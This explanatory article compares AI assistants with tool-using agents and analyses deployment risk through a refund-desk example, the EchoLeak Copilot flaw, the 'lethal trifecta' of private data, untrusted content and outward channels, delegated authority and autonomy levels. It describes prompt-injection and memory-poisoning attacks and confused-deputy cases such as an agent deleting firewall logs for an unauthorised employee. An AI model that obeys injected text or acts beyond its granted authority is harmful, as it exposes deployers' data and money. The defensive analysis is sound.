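# AI assistants and AI agents: how the difference bears on deployment risk

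## What AI assistants and AI agents are

An AI assistant is a system that answers questions or drafts text on request and leaves it to a person to act. An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using tools, which are ordinary software that can search a database, send an email or make a payment. Both can use the same model. A retailer could use a language model to explain its returns policy to customers, then connect that model to its payment system and let it issue refunds. Once connected, the model's mistakes could lead to wrong payments as well as wrong answers. Regulators and the deployer, meaning the organisation that puts the system into use, have to decide whether that difference calls for different precautions.

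The question matters now because many large companies have moved beyond trials of agents. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed companies in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 per cent reported scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier.

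### From a language model to a product

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation, one word or part of a word at a time. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. On its own, it can't look up current information, such as today's stock levels, and it keeps nothing from one request to the next. To make a product, a developer has to build other software around it.

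The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the parts of that software, starting with those that even a simple chatbot has. Besides the model, these include instructions, which the developer writes in plain language to set the system's role and limits ("answer only questions about orders and returns"). They often also include memory, which is stored information, such as earlier conversations or a policy manual, that the software can retrieve and add to the model's input. This makes the input longer but does not change the model itself.

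An agent needs more parts than an assistant. Its model can usually plan the steps a task requires, because developers have trained it to do so. It has tools that let it write to files and databases, control devices or carry out transactions. It may use protocols, which are standard formats for passing messages between an agent and its tools or between agents. A second agent can itself serve as a tool, so that a supervising agent hands part of a job to a specialist. IMDA also includes controls and logs to keep the agent in check. Controls limit what the agent may access and set when a person must approve an action, and logs record what the agent did.

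Most of this inventory is conventional software that the deployer or its suppliers configure, so one can infer rather little about what a product can do from the model it runs on. A model that can only read an order database makes a very different system from the same model with full access to the company's bank account.

Hannah Moran of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defined agents in a workshop as "models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025). In this loop, the software gives the result of each tool back to the model, and the model's next output depends on it. If a search for an order finds nothing, the model can request a search by the customer's name instead, even if nobody programmed that step in advance.

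### One tool call, from request to effect

A tool call is a request that the model writes in a fixed format for other software to execute. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." A separate program carries out the request, and the result goes back into the conversation.

Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* uses a weather lookup as its worked example. A developer gives the model a tool's name, a sentence on what it does, and the one input it requires, a location. When a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model responds with the tool's name and San Francisco as the location. The developer's program runs the lookup and sends back "15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy", which the model uses to write a reply to the user.

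A refund works the same way, but more is at stake. Suppose a retailer has given its model two tools, one to look up an order and one to issue a refund. A customer writes that the kettle in order 4471 arrived cracked and asks for the $60 back.

1. The retailer's software sends the model the refund policy, the customer's message and the descriptions of both tools.
2. The model outputs a request to look up order 4471. Nothing outside the conversation has happened yet.
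3. The software queries the order database and gets an answer: delivered nine days ago, $60 paid, no earlier refund.
4. The software sends the model the whole conversation again, with the database's answer at the end. The model now outputs a request to issue a refund, with the order number, the amount and the reason filled in.
5. The software passes the request to the payment provider. The provider moves $60 to the customer's account and returns a confirmation number.
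6. The software sends the confirmation to the model, which writes a message telling the customer that the money is on its way. This output contains no further tool request, so the loop ends.

Between steps 4 and 5, the retailer's software turns the model's text into a payment. Until then, the refund is only a few lines of output, and the software could instead reject any amount above $100 or put the request in a queue for a clerk. If it queued the request, the product would be a drafting aid even though the model's output was the same, because the effect of an output depends on the code that receives it.

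The deployer does not always own that code. Anthropic distinguishes between tools that run in the customer's own application and a smaller group, including web search and code execution, that run on Anthropic's servers. When a request uses web search, the model may run several searches before any response comes back, without involving the customer's application in between. A deployer that wants to inspect every step needs to know which kind of tool it has enabled.

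A loop also needs a way to stop. It usually stops when the model produces a final answer, but it can also stop because the output reaches a length limit or the model refuses the task. In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang add that developers commonly cap the number of rounds. They stress the value of the results returned at each step, since a database record or an error message is more reliable evidence for the model than its own previous output. They also warn that errors can compound. If the lookup in step 3 returned the wrong customer's order, every later step would build on that mistake, and the final message would read as smoothly as if the order were correct.

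### Why product names do not settle the matter

In everyday use, assistants and agents differ in who takes the initiative. IBM's *AI agents vs. AI assistants*, by Hu, Downie and Finio, calls assistants reactive because they perform tasks at a user's request, and agents proactive because they can continue towards a goal after a first prompt. Security agencies focus instead on where the output goes. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, contrasts generative AI, which makes content for people to use or act on, with agentic AI, which connects to other software and can act without a person stepping in. Both contrasts are sensible, but IMDA notes that there is no consensus on what defines an agent, and vendors name their products as they please.

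Coding products can do more than their labels suggest. Anthropic sells a program, Claude Code, that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *Overview* of the product calls it both an "agentic coding tool" and an "AI-powered coding assistant", and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* calls it an "agentic assistant". According to Anthropic's *Claude Code*, the program runs a project's tests, reads the errors, changes the code and runs the tests again until they pass, and it can automatically record the fixes in the project's history. Under any of these labels, it is a model using tools in a loop. A manager who approved "a coding assistant", expecting it to suggest lines for a programmer to accept, would have approved a program that can change code and run commands itself.

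Conversely, Schluntz and Zhang report that some of Anthropic's customers use "agent" for systems that follow a predefined path. Schluntz and Zhang call these systems workflows and reserve "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps and tool use. A refund workflow might always look up the order first, then use a model to sort the complaint into "damaged", "late" or "other", and then apply a fixed rule for that category. The model never chooses the next step. Many products fall between the two. According to IMDA, most agents inside companies combine fixed rules with some freedom for the model.

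Marketing makes the confusion worse. The research firm Gartner (2025) uses the term "agent washing" for vendors who rebrand existing assistants, chatbots and robotic process automation (software that repeats a set series of clicks and entries) as agents without giving them much ability to act as such. In June 2025 it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors were genuine (reported in Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped*, 2025). The estimate is poor evidence about the market today because of its age and because it depends on how Gartner defines a genuine agent vendor, but it is a reason to read adoption figures with some care, including McKinsey's. Tinkoff and colleagues defined agents as systems that can plan and execute several steps of a workflow autonomously, but respondents judged for themselves whether their companies' products fitted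 that definition.

Even writers who set out to explain the difference describe it inconsistently. Hu and colleagues state that assistants can use tools within a set of predefined functions, and give ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot as examples of assistants that connect to other software. They later say assistants are reliable in most cases because they "do not use external tools". Each statement is true of some products that vendors sell as assistants, but both cannot be true of the same product.

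A scripted workflow can also do damage. If its fixed rule is to pay every complaint in the "damaged" category, the company pays out money each time the model puts a complaint there by mistake, even though the model does not direct the workflow. So a deployer who knows that a product is "not really an agent" still does not know whether it can spend money. Deployers learn more by listing what the system can read, what it can change, and what it can commit them to.

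### A refund desk in three versions

We can make such a list for the retailer with the cracked kettle. The company and its numbers are invented, but the task is realistic. Schluntz and Zhang name issuing refunds among the actions that software can handle in customer support, and in one of the warning scenarios from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker reaches the billing and refund agents in a support system.

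The retailer makes 1,000 refund decisions a day, and the average refund is $60. It is considering three ways to use the same language model, which wrongly grants 2 per cent of all requests. In Deployment A, the model tells customers what the refund policy is and whether it seems to cover them, and staff handle the refunds as before. In Deployment B, the model reads each request and drafts a refund for a clerk to approve or reject. In Deployment C, the model approves or rejects each request itself and pays the refunds it approves.

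| | What it can read | What it can change | What it can commit the retailer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The refund policy and the customer's message | Nothing in the retailer's systems; it only shows text to the customer | No payment, though a customer may rely on a wrong statement of the policy |
| B | The same, plus order and payment records | The clerk's queue, where it places drafts | Nothing until the clerk approves; then one refund |
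| C | The same as B | Order records and, through the payment provider, the retailer's money | One refund per decision, as soon as the tool runs |

The model makes the same mistake 20 times a day in all three. In C, each mistake pays out a refund. If these refunds are of average size, the retailer loses $1,200 a day, or $36,000 in a 30-day month, and it has not yet capped what C may pay out. In B, the daily loss is between nothing and $1,200, depending on how many bad drafts the clerk catches. One clerk working an eight-hour day would have just under 29 seconds for each draft. In A, if the model is wrong about the policy as often when explaining it as when applying it, 20 customers a day are wrongly told that they qualify for a refund, but no money moves until one of them takes it up with the staff.

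The 2 per cent covers only refunds the model should have refused. The model may also refuse refunds to customers who deserve them. Those errors would not appear in the retailer's refund total, because their cost falls first on the customers.

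## Output-only systems and tool access

A deployment is output-only if its only effect on the world is the content it shows to a person. The software around the model must send the model's output only to a screen, and no other program may treat any part of that output as a request to carry out. The software may keep logs for auditors, as long as it doesn't later feed them back to the model.

Output-only systems can still cause harm. If an assistant wrongly tells a customer that she can't return her cracked kettle, she may throw it away. But she loses something only if she acts on the answer, and she can check the policy first.

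The definition applies to the deployment, not to the model inside it. For example, Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, notes that ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive files only if the user gives it access, such as through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with the user's login details, or a code tool with the right access keys. Giving it access doesn't change the model. Similarly, a retailer could keep even the most capable model on sale output-only by not connecting it to any tools.

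### The parts of an action-space

A system's action-space is everything its tools and their permissions allow it to do. IMDA describes it in terms of which systems the tools can access and what they can do there.

The tools with the least reach work only in a sandbox, a closed environment where software cannot affect any other system. A model that analyses a copy of a retailer's sales for last month in a sandbox can produce a wrong total, but it can't damage the sales records. Other tools reach internal systems, such as the retailer's order database. Some reach external systems, which belong to another company, such as a payment provider or an airline. A deployer that sends a mistaken request to an external system will often need that company's help to correct it.

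Within each system, some tools can only read, while others can also write, meaning they can add, change or delete something. Stein makes a similar distinction: perception tools fetch data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. Stein collected 177,436 public tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools, and estimated their use from downloads. Action tools rose from 27 per cent of use in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. Downloads don't show whether anyone ran a tool, and 90 per cent of them were for software development, so the figures reflect programming much better than work such as handling refunds. Still, they suggest that people who build agents have moved quickly from letting them read to letting them write.

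The number of actions the tools allow also matters. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, advises organisations to cap tool calls, retries and spending, because an agent that repeats a task in a loop can run up a large bill. A tool that pays out money also needs a daily limit on the number of payments or their total, because a cap on each payment doesn't limit the overall loss. If the retailer caps each refund at $100 and the model makes 1,000 decisions a day, the tool could still pay out $100,000 a day, or more if the model called it twice for the same request.

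Control of a whole computer or browser widens an agent's action-space most. IMDA notes that an agent with this access can do whatever a person can do by scrolling, clicking and typing, without anyone having built a specific tool. This access is also much harder to limit. Ordinary software can check the amount in a refund request before any money moves, but a request to click the mouse contains only a position on the screen. The same click might close a window or approve the month's payroll, depending on what the screen shows, and the software receiving the request can't determine which from the coordinates.

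An agent's tool inventory may list only "browser", but its action space includes everything permitted by the accounts to which the browser is logged in. A deployer that provides a browser therefore has to limit the agent mainly through those accounts. Stein found that such general-purpose tools drove the growth in action tools. They also expose the model to more text from strangers when it browses the open web.

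### Cases near the boundary

Stein counts web search as perception, while IMDA gives it as an example of taking action. Both classifications have some basis, because a search changes no records but sends the query outside the system. Suppose a manager pastes a draft redundancy letter into a chatbot with web search and asks about notice periods, and the model includes the employee's name in its search query. The software has then taken a small action by sending the name to the search company. The manager could have stopped it only if the product had displayed the query first. The deployer could have switched search off, but if the search runs on the model provider's servers, the deployer may have no chance to inspect a particular query before it goes out.

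Opening a web page can reveal more than searching does, because the request goes to whoever runs the site and the address itself can carry information. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a design rule for developers, describes a travel assistant whose software limits this risk by opening only addresses that trusted sources have returned, never ones the model has composed.

Generated code raises the opposite difficulty, because a person may run it without reading it. Suppose a programmer asks for a script to tidy up old files, pastes it into her command line unread, and it deletes the wrong folder. The chatbot was still output-only under the definition, because she ran the script and could have stopped it. The folder is just as lost as if the software had run the script itself, but the definition identifies a point at which a person could have intervened. It doesn't measure how often people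 do, so a deployer that knows its staff run code unread should not be much reassured by it. The Isle of Man centre advises training users to treat output as untrusted, especially when it suggests running commands. An employer can also restrict what the programmer's account may delete. If the product runs the script by itself, the deployment is no longer output-only, even if the programmer could have read the code on her screen.

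If a draft goes out automatically after a delay, sending it is an action by the system. Suppose the retailer changed Deployment B so that the software pays any refund the clerk has not rejected within 24 hours. If the clerk reviews only 700 of the day's 1,000 drafts, the software pays the other 300 unread. At an error rate of 2 per cent, about six of those are wrong and the retailer loses $360. The clerk could have stopped these payments, but only by seeing the drafts in time. When the clerk is on holiday, nobody reviews any drafts and B operates like C. In one configuration Meta describes for an email assistant, a person must validate a message's contents before the software may send it. A timer removes that safeguard because the software can send a message that nobody has checked.

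Memory is easier to overlook, because the effect comes later and may fall on someone else. The Isle of Man centre warns that an attacker can plant misleading notes in an assistant's memory that influence future sessions or other users. A customer might tell the refund assistant that damage claims no longer need a photograph, and the software might save this as a fact about the policy. Saving the note is an action, and it causes the next customer to get wrong advice even though the assistant has no payment tool or database access. That customer can't prevent this or know that the note exists, but the deployer can prevent it by keeping each user's memory separate, checking notes before storing them and letting them expire, all of which the centre recommends.

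### EchoLeak: a reading assistant that could expose data

A system with read-only access can't alter data, but it can disclose it. An assistant that can only read a company's files could show the salary table to the wrong employee just by displaying text. The deployer could prevent this leak by limiting which files the assistant can read for that employee. The danger is greater if the software around the model can also send information to people outside the company.

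The best-documented example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security discovered, named and published in June 2025. Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, where it mostly reads a user's documents and messages and produces suggestions. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that an outsider could have used the flaw to obtain internal emails, spreadsheets and chats without the user clicking on anything. Copilot's access rules limited each employee to his or her own data, but the danger remained because that data could itself be sensitive (heise online, *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*).

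Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw. Aim found it in January and reported it. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, discovered related security problems in May, and had finished by the time Aim published. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that this was a very long time for such a fix. He said it took so long partly because the problem was new and the right teams at Microsoft first had to learn about it.

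Nobody is known to have exploited EchoLeak. Microsoft said that it had fixed the flaw, that customers were unaffected and that they did not need to take any action. Because Microsoft runs the service, outsiders have little means of checking its claim that customers were unaffected. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), an entry in a public database of security flaws, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which recorded exploitation as "none" three days after publication.

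In the same entry, Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US standards institute NIST rated it 7.5. Both judged that an attacker needed no special access or help from the user, and that the loss of confidentiality would be high. Microsoft's score is higher because Microsoft also judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data.

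GCVE's classification of the weakness is more useful for drawing the boundary. The category covers output that a program sends to other software without first removing parts that the other software may treat as special. Another program therefore processed Copilot's text before it reached an employee, so Copilot was not output-only in the sense defined above, even though it looked like a tool for reading and summarising. If an attacker had used the flaw, data would have left the company, which counts as an action. The employee could not have prevented this by declining to click, and the fix had to come from Microsoft.

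Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory published in June after the earlier repair, describes another critical flaw that could let an outsider obtain information from Copilot. This one required some action by the user. Microsoft again reported no exploitation and had already fixed the flaw.

### Private data, untrusted content and an outward channel

An AI agent can let a stranger steal data if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). A deployer might reasonably approve each of these properties separately without noticing the risk they create together.

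The combination is dangerous because of prompt injection, which is text in an email, document or web page that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. The software joins the user's request and the material the model reads into one input, and models can't reliably tell which parts are the user's instructions and which parts a stranger wrote.

With any one of the three properties missing, this form of theft fails.

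- Without private data, an injected instruction can make the system send something out, but there is nothing worth stealing.
- Without untrusted content, the attacker has no way to get an instruction to the model. The system may still send data to the wrong place by mistake.
- Without an outward channel, the model may follow the instruction and look up the private data, but the result goes no further than the user's own screen.

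When all three are present, the attacker's text can cause the model to fetch the data and the software to send it away. Checking tools one at a time therefore does not work. The project that maintains MCP, Model Context Protocol (2026), gives the example of an email search tool, whose risk depends on what else is connected in the same session. Users routinely combine tools from several suppliers.

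Some outward channels are not obvious. Willison points out that loading an image from a web address can pass information to whoever runs that address, and so can a link that the user clicks. By June 2025 Willison had listed 17 attacks of this kind that researchers had reported against products from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Slack. The vendors usually responded by closing the outward channel. That works when one company controls the whole product, but it doesn't protect a customer who later connects another tool that can send data out.

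Some vendors sell filters that detect injected instructions. Willison is deeply suspicious of them, and says a product that catches 95 per cent of attacks would fail by the standards of web security. If each attempt independently has a 5 per cent chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who sends 20 differently worded messages has about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, but attackers can learn from their failures, which makes the defender's position worse. Removing one of the three properties blocks the whole route instead of just reducing the number of successful attacks.

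Meta turned Willison's observation into a rule for developers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, a system should have at most two of the three properties within one session. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the system's actions, or the deployer must have another reliable way to validate them. Meta also permits a system to change its configuration partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

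Meta widened the outward channel to include any change of state, such as a booking or a payment. This version suits a refund desk better, because a thief can take money without extracting data. But the rule can make an agent less useful. An email assistant is useful largely because it reads strangers' messages, knows its owner's affairs and sends replies. Meta concedes that the rule is hard to apply to tasks that run in the background, where stopping for approval is disruptive or ineffective. It also says that a design which satisfies the rule can fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it, and that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. The retailer's 20 wrong refunds a day could therefore happen without an attacker.

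### Recording tools and permissions before release

To apply any of this, a deployer needs an accurate list of what its system can do, and the descriptions that come with tools are a poor basis for one. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a supplier can label a tool as read-only, as destructive or as reaching the outside world, and an application may use these labels to decide when to ask for confirmation. MCP calls these labels hints, and a tool labeled read-only can still delete files. Many suppliers provide no labels. The standard's default is then to treat the tool as possibly destructive and possibly able to reach the outside world, but applications differ in how strictly they follow that default. For a firm guarantee, the MCP project recommends network controls or a sandbox.

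*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording an agent's powers. The form is based on the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that lets a buyer check whether any has a known flaw. Such a list might show that an agent includes a browser component, but not whether the agent can email an outsider without approval. The proposed form adds the agent's tools, the permissions on each, the reach of its login credentials, what it remembers, which actions need approval, and what it logs. With these entries, a reviewer can ask what the agent can do without a human, which outside systems it can affect, what sensitive data it can see or remember, and whether anyone could reconstruct an incident afterwards.

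The form is most useful when an agent's setup changes. Dutta and Moharir use the term "authority drift" for when an agent gains power although its model and code seem unchanged, for instance because someone adds a tool with write access, broadens a credential or drops an approval step. They filled in the form for 13 open-source agents and then made 33 such changes to the entries. Their program detected all 33 and identified the type of each.

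This result is weaker than it sounds because Dutta and Moharir made the changes in the form itself, so the test shows that a program can compare two versions of a document. If a developer connects a new tool and doesn't declare it, the comparison will find nothing, and they accept that the method depends on accurate declarations. They report that the form shows every category of risk they considered, while an ordinary software list shows about a tenth, but they chose both the categories and the entries. They describe the form as an aid to review, not a safety certificate, which seems right. Their scores for how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident are more informative. Coding agents did best, averaging 34.6 out of 100, and agents that answer questions from stored documents averaged 21.

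### Finding the action-space of the refund desk

A small deployer can do without a formal schema. It can find the action-space of a system in six steps.

1. List every tool, including those that came with the product, such as web search and memory.
2. For each tool, find the account or key it uses, and write down everything that account permits. If the tool's description promises less, go by the account.
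3. Note whether the tool works in a sandbox, an internal system or an external one, whether it can write, and what limits the number and size of its actions.
4. Follow the model's output to every program that receives it, including chat windows that load images and timers that send drafts.
5. Look at the whole session and mark where private data, untrusted content and an outward channel occur together.
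6. Keep the list, and compare it with the live system whenever anyone changes a tool, a permission or an approval step.

Deployment A, which explains the refund policy, has no tools. The retailer's software puts the policy into the model's input and shows the customer the reply. The deployment is output-only as long as it has no shared memory (step 1) and the chat window doesn't fetch images from addresses in the reply (step 4). The customer's message is untrusted, but the system holds no private data except what that customer has typed.

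Deployment B, which drafts refunds for a clerk, isn't output-only, because it writes to the clerk's queue. Step 2 matters most here. Suppose a developer built the order lookup by letting the model write database commands and, to save time, gave the tool a clerk's login. The tool would be described as "look up an order", but the model could also use it to change one. The retailer should replace that login with a read-only account. B also combines private records with text from strangers, so step 4 has to establish that the queue doesn't load a draft's links or images before the clerk has looked at it.

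Deployment C, which pays refunds itself, has all three properties: it reads private records, it reads whatever the customer writes, and it both replies to the customer and moves money. The customer may be the attacker, and a cleverly worded complaint might get C to include someone else's address in its ordinary reply. The retailer can prevent this by having the lookup tool return only the logged-in customer's orders, with the check made by ordinary software that the model's output cannot override. This does not stop the same customer from persuading C to refund her own order. For that, the retailer needs limits in the payment software, and C has no limit on what it may pay out, as shown in step 3.

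## Delegated authority and autonomy

A list of tools and permissions tells a deployer what its refund system can do, but not what anyone has allowed it to do or how much it does without asking. In Deployment C, the payment tool accepts any amount, but the manager who approved the system may have been thinking of small appliances such as kettles and toasters. If C refunds a $900 cooker, the tool has worked as built, but the retailer has paid out money that nobody agreed to risk.

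### Ability, authority and autonomy

A system's ability, or action-space, is whatever its tools and permissions make possible. Delegated authority is the power to act on behalf of a person or organisation, with effects that bind or burden them. Someone who holds that power must grant part of it to the system. Autonomy is how far the system decides its own steps without a person's instruction or approval.

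A system can have ability without authority, as when Deployment B's lookup tool could change orders that the retailer wanted it only to read. A system can also be authorised to do something it has no means of doing. The retailer might authorise C to refund purchases made with gift cards but never connect it to the gift-card system. Those customers would have to wait for a member of staff, which is annoying but costs the retailer little. Ability without authority can be expensive, so deployers should look for it first.

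Authority and autonomy also vary separately. Suppose the retailer also sells fitted kitchens, and one agent has a credential to refund up to $20,000 but must wait for a manager to approve the amount and recipient before every payment. This agent has high authority and low autonomy. Another agent decides which late-delivery complaints deserve a $5 voucher without asking anyone, but the voucher software limits it to $100 a day. This agent has high autonomy and very little authority. Even if it wrongly issued $100 in vouchers every day, it would take 200 days to lose as much as one $20,000 refund that the manager wrongly approved.

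In most companies, different people control an agent's tools, limits and approval requirements, which makes authority drift hard to notice. Suppose that in the same month a developer connects a new tool to the kitchen agent, a finance director raises its limit, and a shift supervisor switches off its approval checkpoint (a point where the agent must stop until a person permits the next action). The agent could then issue large refunds without human review, even though no one decided to allow this.

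### How authority passes along a chain

Authority passes to a tool in several steps, and limits can be lost along the way. In this example, a refunds manager lets Deployment C pay refunds for damaged goods and arrange for a courier to collect them.

| Step | Whose authority | For what task | With what limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager grants access | The retailer's, which she may exercise over refunds | Refunds for damaged goods, and their collection | $100 a refund, until the end of the month |
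| The agent receives a credential | The retailer's, in a form that software can check | "Issue refunds" and "book couriers" | $100 a refund, until the credential expires |
| The agent calls the payment provider | The retailer's, as owner of the account | A $60 refund on order 4471 | Whatever the provider checks |
| The agent asks a courier company's agent to collect the kettle | The retailer's for the booking, and the customer's for the use of her address | One collection from one address | Ideally one booking, with no power to pay refunds |

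The restriction to damaged goods is lost at the second step. The credential can't enforce it because the payment provider has no way of knowing whether a kettle was cracked. The restriction remains only in the model's instructions, so a refund for an undamaged kettle would pass every check the provider makes.

The credential is usually an access token, a string of characters that software presents to a service instead of a password. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes how OAuth, a common standard, produces one. The account owner consents, and a server issues a token that records what it permits and for how long. The token's contents then stay fixed, so if the manager suspends all refunds at noon, a token valid until midnight may keep working unless the provider checks with the issuer at each request.

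OAuth also works poorly when agents delegate to other agents. If C passes its own token to the courier's agent, it also gives that agent the power to pay refunds. The alternative is to issue a new, narrower token for each handover, but a long chain then needs many tokens. Ibrahim and Li want authority to shrink at every handover and the access system to evaluate the whole chain each time an agent makes a request, including conditions such as "expires in 10 seconds". They support the design with mathematical proofs and with speed tests on large artificial sets of access rules. This is good evidence that the checks would work as designed, but a manager could still write the wrong conditions.

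*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, also argues for a check at each tool call. It separates authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which establishes whether that party may do what it is asking to do. For example, a genuine token shows that a request came from the refund agent, but not whether the agent may pay this customer $60 today.

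Surapani and colleagues rank the parties by authority, from the human user down through the deployer, the lead agent and any helper agents to the tool, and treat the user as the source of legitimate authority. This suits a personal assistant that books its owner's flights, but it fits a refund desk less well. There, the user is a customer, who can permit the retailer to use her address but cannot authorise a payment from the retailer's money. The review recognises that a deployer's policy may prohibit what a user requests, but a refund desk needs a stricter rule, under which a customer's request never counts as permission to pay.

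### An employee's login or an identity of its own

The quickest way to set up an agent is to let it log in as an employee. Suppose C uses the account of a clerk named Maria. Nobody has to create new permissions, and C can't do anything that Maria couldn't do. But it can do everything she can, including things unrelated to refunds, such as reading her payslips. If the records list 400 refunds under Maria's name last Sunday, an investigator can't tell which ones she made herself. And if the retailer shuts the agent out by changing her password, it also shuts Maria out until she gets the new one.

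An agent with its own identity has an account in its own name. The retailer can tell the agent's refunds from Maria's in the logs, and can suspend the agent without interrupting her work. Ibrahim and Li require this separation, saying that an agent should not impersonate a user and should act only when a user has delegated something to it. They would still let an employee's assistant use the employee's existing rights to documents, so that the company doesn't have to write a second set of rules.

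An agent with its own identity can also have that identity stolen. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies warn that attackers can steal an agent's secret key when an organisation never changes it, protects it badly or shares it among several agents. The thief can then act under a name that other systems trust, and software that looks for unusual behaviour may not detect this. If several agents share a key, the organisation also can't tell from the logs which of them acted.

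An agent that serves many people tends to be given the permissions of its most senior user. If 30 clerks use a refund agent and some may refund up to $500, the agent's account needs a $500 limit. A junior clerk who may refund only $50 could then have the agent issue a $400 refund. To prevent this, the software has to check both the agent's limit and the clerk's limit on every request and apply the lower one, as Ibrahim and Li's design would.

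### The confused deputy

Security researchers call an agent in this position a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone with fewer rights misuses to do what they could not do themselves. The program breaks no access rule, because its own account permits the action.

To explain the problem, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an invented organisation that uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, when the agent goes live. Other agents begin to rely on its approvals. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the agent's work and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. No alert goes off, and the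 logs record a trusted agent doing its usual job, so the organisation takes longer to notice.

The attacker needed access only to something the organisation considered low-risk, and never had to break into the payment system. The agent had its own identity, but that did not help. The logs correctly recorded the agent as the source of the payments, but not who had caused the requests. A useful log therefore has to record the whole chain of requests.

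An attacker may not need to compromise anything. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious employee asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent can write to any file on the company's devices, so it deletes the logs, even though the employee is outside the IT group authorized to order this. Checking the agent's permissions would not have blocked the request, so the company needed to check whether the employee was allowed to have logs deleted.

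Surapani and colleagues regard prompt injection as a version of the same problem, in which an agent acts on text from an email or a web page with its user's authority. Training a model to ignore hostile text may reduce the number of bad requests, but deployers should also look for a defence in the software that receives the requests, which can refuse them because of where they came from. Every customer at the refund desk is in the same position as the employee in the patch scenario, because she can't pay herself a refund but is writing to a program that can pay her one.

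### Five levels of autonomy

How long a confused deputy keeps acting depends partly on how closely people supervise it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, define five levels of autonomy by the user's role.

1. As an operator, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent.
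3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent takes the lead.
4. As an approver, the user decides only when the agent needs permission, for example before a risky step.
5. As an observer, the user can watch the agent and stop it, but takes no part in the work.

In Deployment B the clerk is an approver, and in Deployment C the staff are at most observers. The retailer can use the same model for both, so the level of autonomy is a design decision, as Feng and colleagues treat it. A buyer can ask a vendor which level on the scale a product has, which is more definite than asking whether it is "autonomous".

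But the scale covers only the user's role, not the agent's authority. The voucher agent is at level 5, though it has authority over only $100 a day. The kitchen agent is at level 4, and a single mistake by it can cost $20,000. A regulator who based duties on the level alone would impose heavier duties for the voucher agent than for the kitchen agent.

It is also unclear whether "the user" at a refund desk is the customer who writes to the system, the clerk who approves its drafts, or the manager who answers for the losses. A wrong refusal hurts the customer most, but she has none of the five roles. The level doesn't measure the quality of supervision either, since a clerk counts as an approver with 29 seconds or ten minutes for each draft. One system can also operate at several levels, for instance by looking up orders freely but asking before it pays. A deployer would therefore do better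 to assign a level to each kind of action than to the whole product.

### Anthropic's study of agents in use

Few public figures exist on how closely people supervise agents in practice. The most detailed come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which used two datasets. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the service other companies use to connect their software to Anthropic's models. Anthropic could examine these calls only individually because it couldn't reliably link them into complete tasks. The second came from Claude Code, its coding program, where it could follow whole sessions.

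A Claude model then read the sampled calls in context, rated each from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and judged whether the action was reversible and whether a person was involved. Anthropic grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while routine health checks on computer systems averaged 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. The two groups resemble the kitchen agent and the voucher agent, although risk is not the same as authority.

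Anthropic found that 80 per cent of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of tool calls. Only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The figures for human involvement are probably too high. Anthropic checked Claude's ratings by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. A conversation can contain a person's words without that person directing the agent, as when an agent moderates someone's message. The figures could also be too low, because a customer's own software may send an action to a reviewer after Anthropic can no longer see it. Anthropic also could not separate real actions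 from tests, and suspected that many of the riskiest were tests.

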